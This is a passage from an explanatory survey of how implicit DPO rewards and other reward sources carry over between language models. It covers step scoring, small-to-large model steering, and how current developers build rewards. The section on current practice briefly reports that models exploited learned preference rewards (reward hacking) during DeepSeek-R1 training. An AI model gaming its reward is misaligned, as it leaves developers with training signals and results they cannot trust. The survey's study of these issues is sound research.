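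A weaker penalty also gives the reward's mistakes more influence. Before the length correction, the preferred answers in the new pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr only on new pairs, its win rate was 13.3% without the correction and 18.9% with it. They saw no steady improvement after three rounds.

Chen and colleagues also checked the labels directly, on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, against 62.4% for an explicit reward model fitted to the same comparisons and 65.6% for a public one fitted to 555,000 comparisons. Lin and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two kinds of label on Gemma-2B. Chen and colleagues fitted their explicit reward model with a software package's recommended settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.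 They also point out that explicit rewards fitted to far more data do better across a wider range of tasks.

He and colleagues take this work as evidence that preference training produces supervision developers can reuse, and they built Ultra-DPO on that idea. The work is good evidence for reuse on the same model, but it doesn't test reuse on a new one.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) tried using an implicit reward to score each step of other models' mathematics solutions. This ordinarily requires a label for every step. A common way to get such labels is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. With ten steps and eight attempts at each, that means 80 samples for one problem.

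An implicit reward makes this unnecessary. If $q_t$ is the sum of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the first $t$ steps, then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r/\beta}\,\middle|\,\text{first } t \text{ steps}\right]$$

where $r$ is the implicit reward of the finished solution. This is a kind of average over the ways in which the reference model might finish. It lies between the ordinary average reward and the highest possible one, and a step's score is the change in $q$ that it causes. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, a correct solution has a reward 2 points higher than a wrong one, and beta is 1. A step that raises the chance of success to 50% then scores 0.61, and a step that lowers it to 5% scores −0.55.

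Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions, then used it to pick the best of 64 solutions by three different models. They judged each solution by its worst step. The last column gives the range for three public explicit reward models, which score only whole answers.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One sample | Picked by the implicit reward | Picked by an explicit reward |
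|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 28.8% | 20.4% to 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 57.0% | 48.2% to 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% to 72.2% |

So an implicit reward can choose well among another model's answers, even when that model is from a different family or nearly nine times as large. The explicit rewards were trained on different data, so the last two columns are only loosely comparable. The implicit reward's lead also disappears on the 70-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that, under the formula, a step's score depends on whether the *reference* model could finish from there, and a larger model may succeed where the smaller one would fail.

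DPO training reduced the scorer's own accuracy at solving math problems from 45.2% to 25.8%. A developer who wants both a good implicit reward and a good language model may therefore have to train two networks, which removes some of DPO's simplicity. However, this scorer didn't need its reference model. Without it, the result for the 70-billion-parameter model was 73.2%, whereas Liu and colleagues' chat rewards had lost 6 to 14 points without theirs. Yuan and colleagues think the reference model is unnecessary here because it had already been through preference training.

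Later methods use such step scores in reinforcement learning, but they update the scorer during training. PRIME, introduced by Cui and colleagues (2025) in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, uses a program to check final answers to mathematics and coding problems and keeps training the implicit reward on the results. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME then combines the step scores with the results of the program's checks. The trained model improved on its fine-tuned starting point by an average of 15.1% on reasoning tests, but this gain reflects those checks as well as the step scores.

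*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents. It fits the reward to pairs of whole task records and uses the previous version of the agent as the reference model. Neither method reuses a fixed reward across models. The implicit form is useful here because developers can refit it with little effort, using only judgements of final results.

### Carrying a small model's reward to a larger one

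*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model's log-ratio to steer a large base model without training it. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for a new reference model, but it is applied one token at a time. The paper's example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities below are invented, and each answer counts as one token.

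| | Paris | Boston | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Ratio of fine-tuned to base | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.08 |
| Large base model | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Large base model times ratio | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Result | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

First, both small models compute their probabilities for the next token. The small fine-tuned model has learned to answer the question with a place, but not which place. Dividing its probabilities by those of the small base model isolates the effect of fine-tuning, which is a strong shift away from the year. The large base model has learned that Ma was born in Paris, but it might well continue with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratios from the small models and rescaling them to add up to one gives "Paris" a probability of 84%. The program samples a token from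 these rescaled probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

Across the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, this gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from using a large fine-tuned model instead of a small one. Helpfulness improved less, and seems to depend more on the size of the fine-tuned model. Most of these small models had learned from example conversations or RLHF, so the result concerns log-ratios in general rather than DPO specifically. One test used DPO to train two small Llama 2 models, one to be helpful and one to be harmless. Blending their implicit rewards let the researchers adjust the balance between these goals while the model was writing. Adding a 70-billion-parameter base model improved both helpfulness and harmlessness.

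The calculation is exact for whole answers but approximate for tokens. As with the step scores, the small model's ratio reflects how a small model would continue the text. The models also have to share a vocabulary, so a Llama log-ratio can't steer Qwen directly. Within a model family, though, the implicit reward can be reused in a way that an ordinary explicit reward can't, because it scores every possible next token at once.

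### What developers reward now

Developers who publish their methods have not settled on either DPO or RLHF. The Allen Institute for AI ran DPO and then reinforcement learning on Tulu 3 in 2024, and did the same for Olmo 3 in November 2025. In April 2025, Meta described using reinforcement learning and then a light round of DPO for Llama 4. The 2025 reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 describe reinforcement learning without a DPO stage. He et al. (2026) still called RLHF and DPO the two dominant approaches to training on human preferences.

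What has changed more is where the reward comes from.

| Model | DPO | Rewards in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Before | Program checks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None reported | Program checks, and learned reward models for general requests |
| Qwen3 | None reported | Program checks, a judging model with reference answers, and a learned reward model |
| Kimi K2 | None reported | Program checks, and the model's own judgements against written rubrics |
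| Olmo 3 | Before | Program checks, and a judging model for chat |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None reported | Program checks, and a judging model with a rubric for each prompt |

All six use programs to check answers where they can, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running code against tests. Developers still use learned scalar rewards mainly for open-ended requests, and some have replaced them even there with a language model that compares answers or applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. DeepSeek said it avoided learned rewards for R1's reasoning training because a model could exploit them and because retraining them would complicate the process. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer use led to reward hacking.

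A program check is the most structural reward discussed here, in the Cowles sense, because it stays the same whichever language model writes the answer. Anyone can read it, and it can be far more accurate than a reward model. One part of *RewardBench 2* asks for answers that obey instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". A few lines of code can check this perfectly, while the best reward model on Malik and colleagues' list picked the one compliant answer out of four 66.3% of the time. But most requests have no such check, and even mathematics is hard to check automatically. Differences in rounding and units caused automatic grading errors so often that Malik and colleagues verified every mathematics item by hand.

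Rubrics are as easy to read as program checks but harder to rely on, because a language model has to apply them. An overseer can see that a rubric requires a candid answer without knowing whether the judge will recognize one. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts the errors of rubric-based judges on *RewardBench 2* by type, and has a separate category for errors that don't come from the rubric. A rubric written for one prompt can be reused with any base model, but only for that prompt. General criteria can be reused for new prompts, but they leave more for the judge to decide.

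A judging model without a rubric is a large learned network, so overseers have to test it much as they would test a scalar reward model. It can give reasons, but these may not be what determined its verdict. Its ratings can also be too coarse to train on. When Malik and colleagues asked judging models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the models often gave several answers the same rating. One advantage for reuse is that a developer can change what a judging model rewards by rewriting its instructions, without collecting new comparisons.

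### Testing reuse at equal cost

None of these studies compares reusing a reward to train a new base model with rerunning DPO on the same comparisons. Researchers could test this fairly by fitting one explicit reward model to 100,000 comparisons, freezing it, and then training base models from three other families in different ways.

| Method on each new base model | What carries over |
|---|---|
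| Online DPO with the frozen explicit reward | The reward |
| Online DPO with a frozen implicit reward from the first model | The reward |
| Online DPO with an explicit reward refitted on the new model | The comparisons |
| Ordinary DPO | The comparisons |

If every method used a DPO update, the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm would not affect the result. This would also avoid the tokenizer problem, since a judge can reread each answer as text. Every method would get the same number of GPU hours per base model, with the hours used to fit a frozen reward divided among the three base models. Ordinary DPO needs the fewest hours, so its remaining hours could be used for tuning. People would judge chat answers, and programs would check mathematics and code. With three runs on each base model and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two methods would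 have a standard error of about 0.9 points. However, three model families can't represent all the others.

If the frozen explicit reward matches the refitted one and beats ordinary DPO, the reward carries over, and a developer who expects to change base models often should keep it. If only the refitted reward beats DPO, developers should keep the comparisons and plan to fit a new reward model for each base model. If ordinary DPO does as well as both, reuse across base models is no reason to fit a separate reward model.
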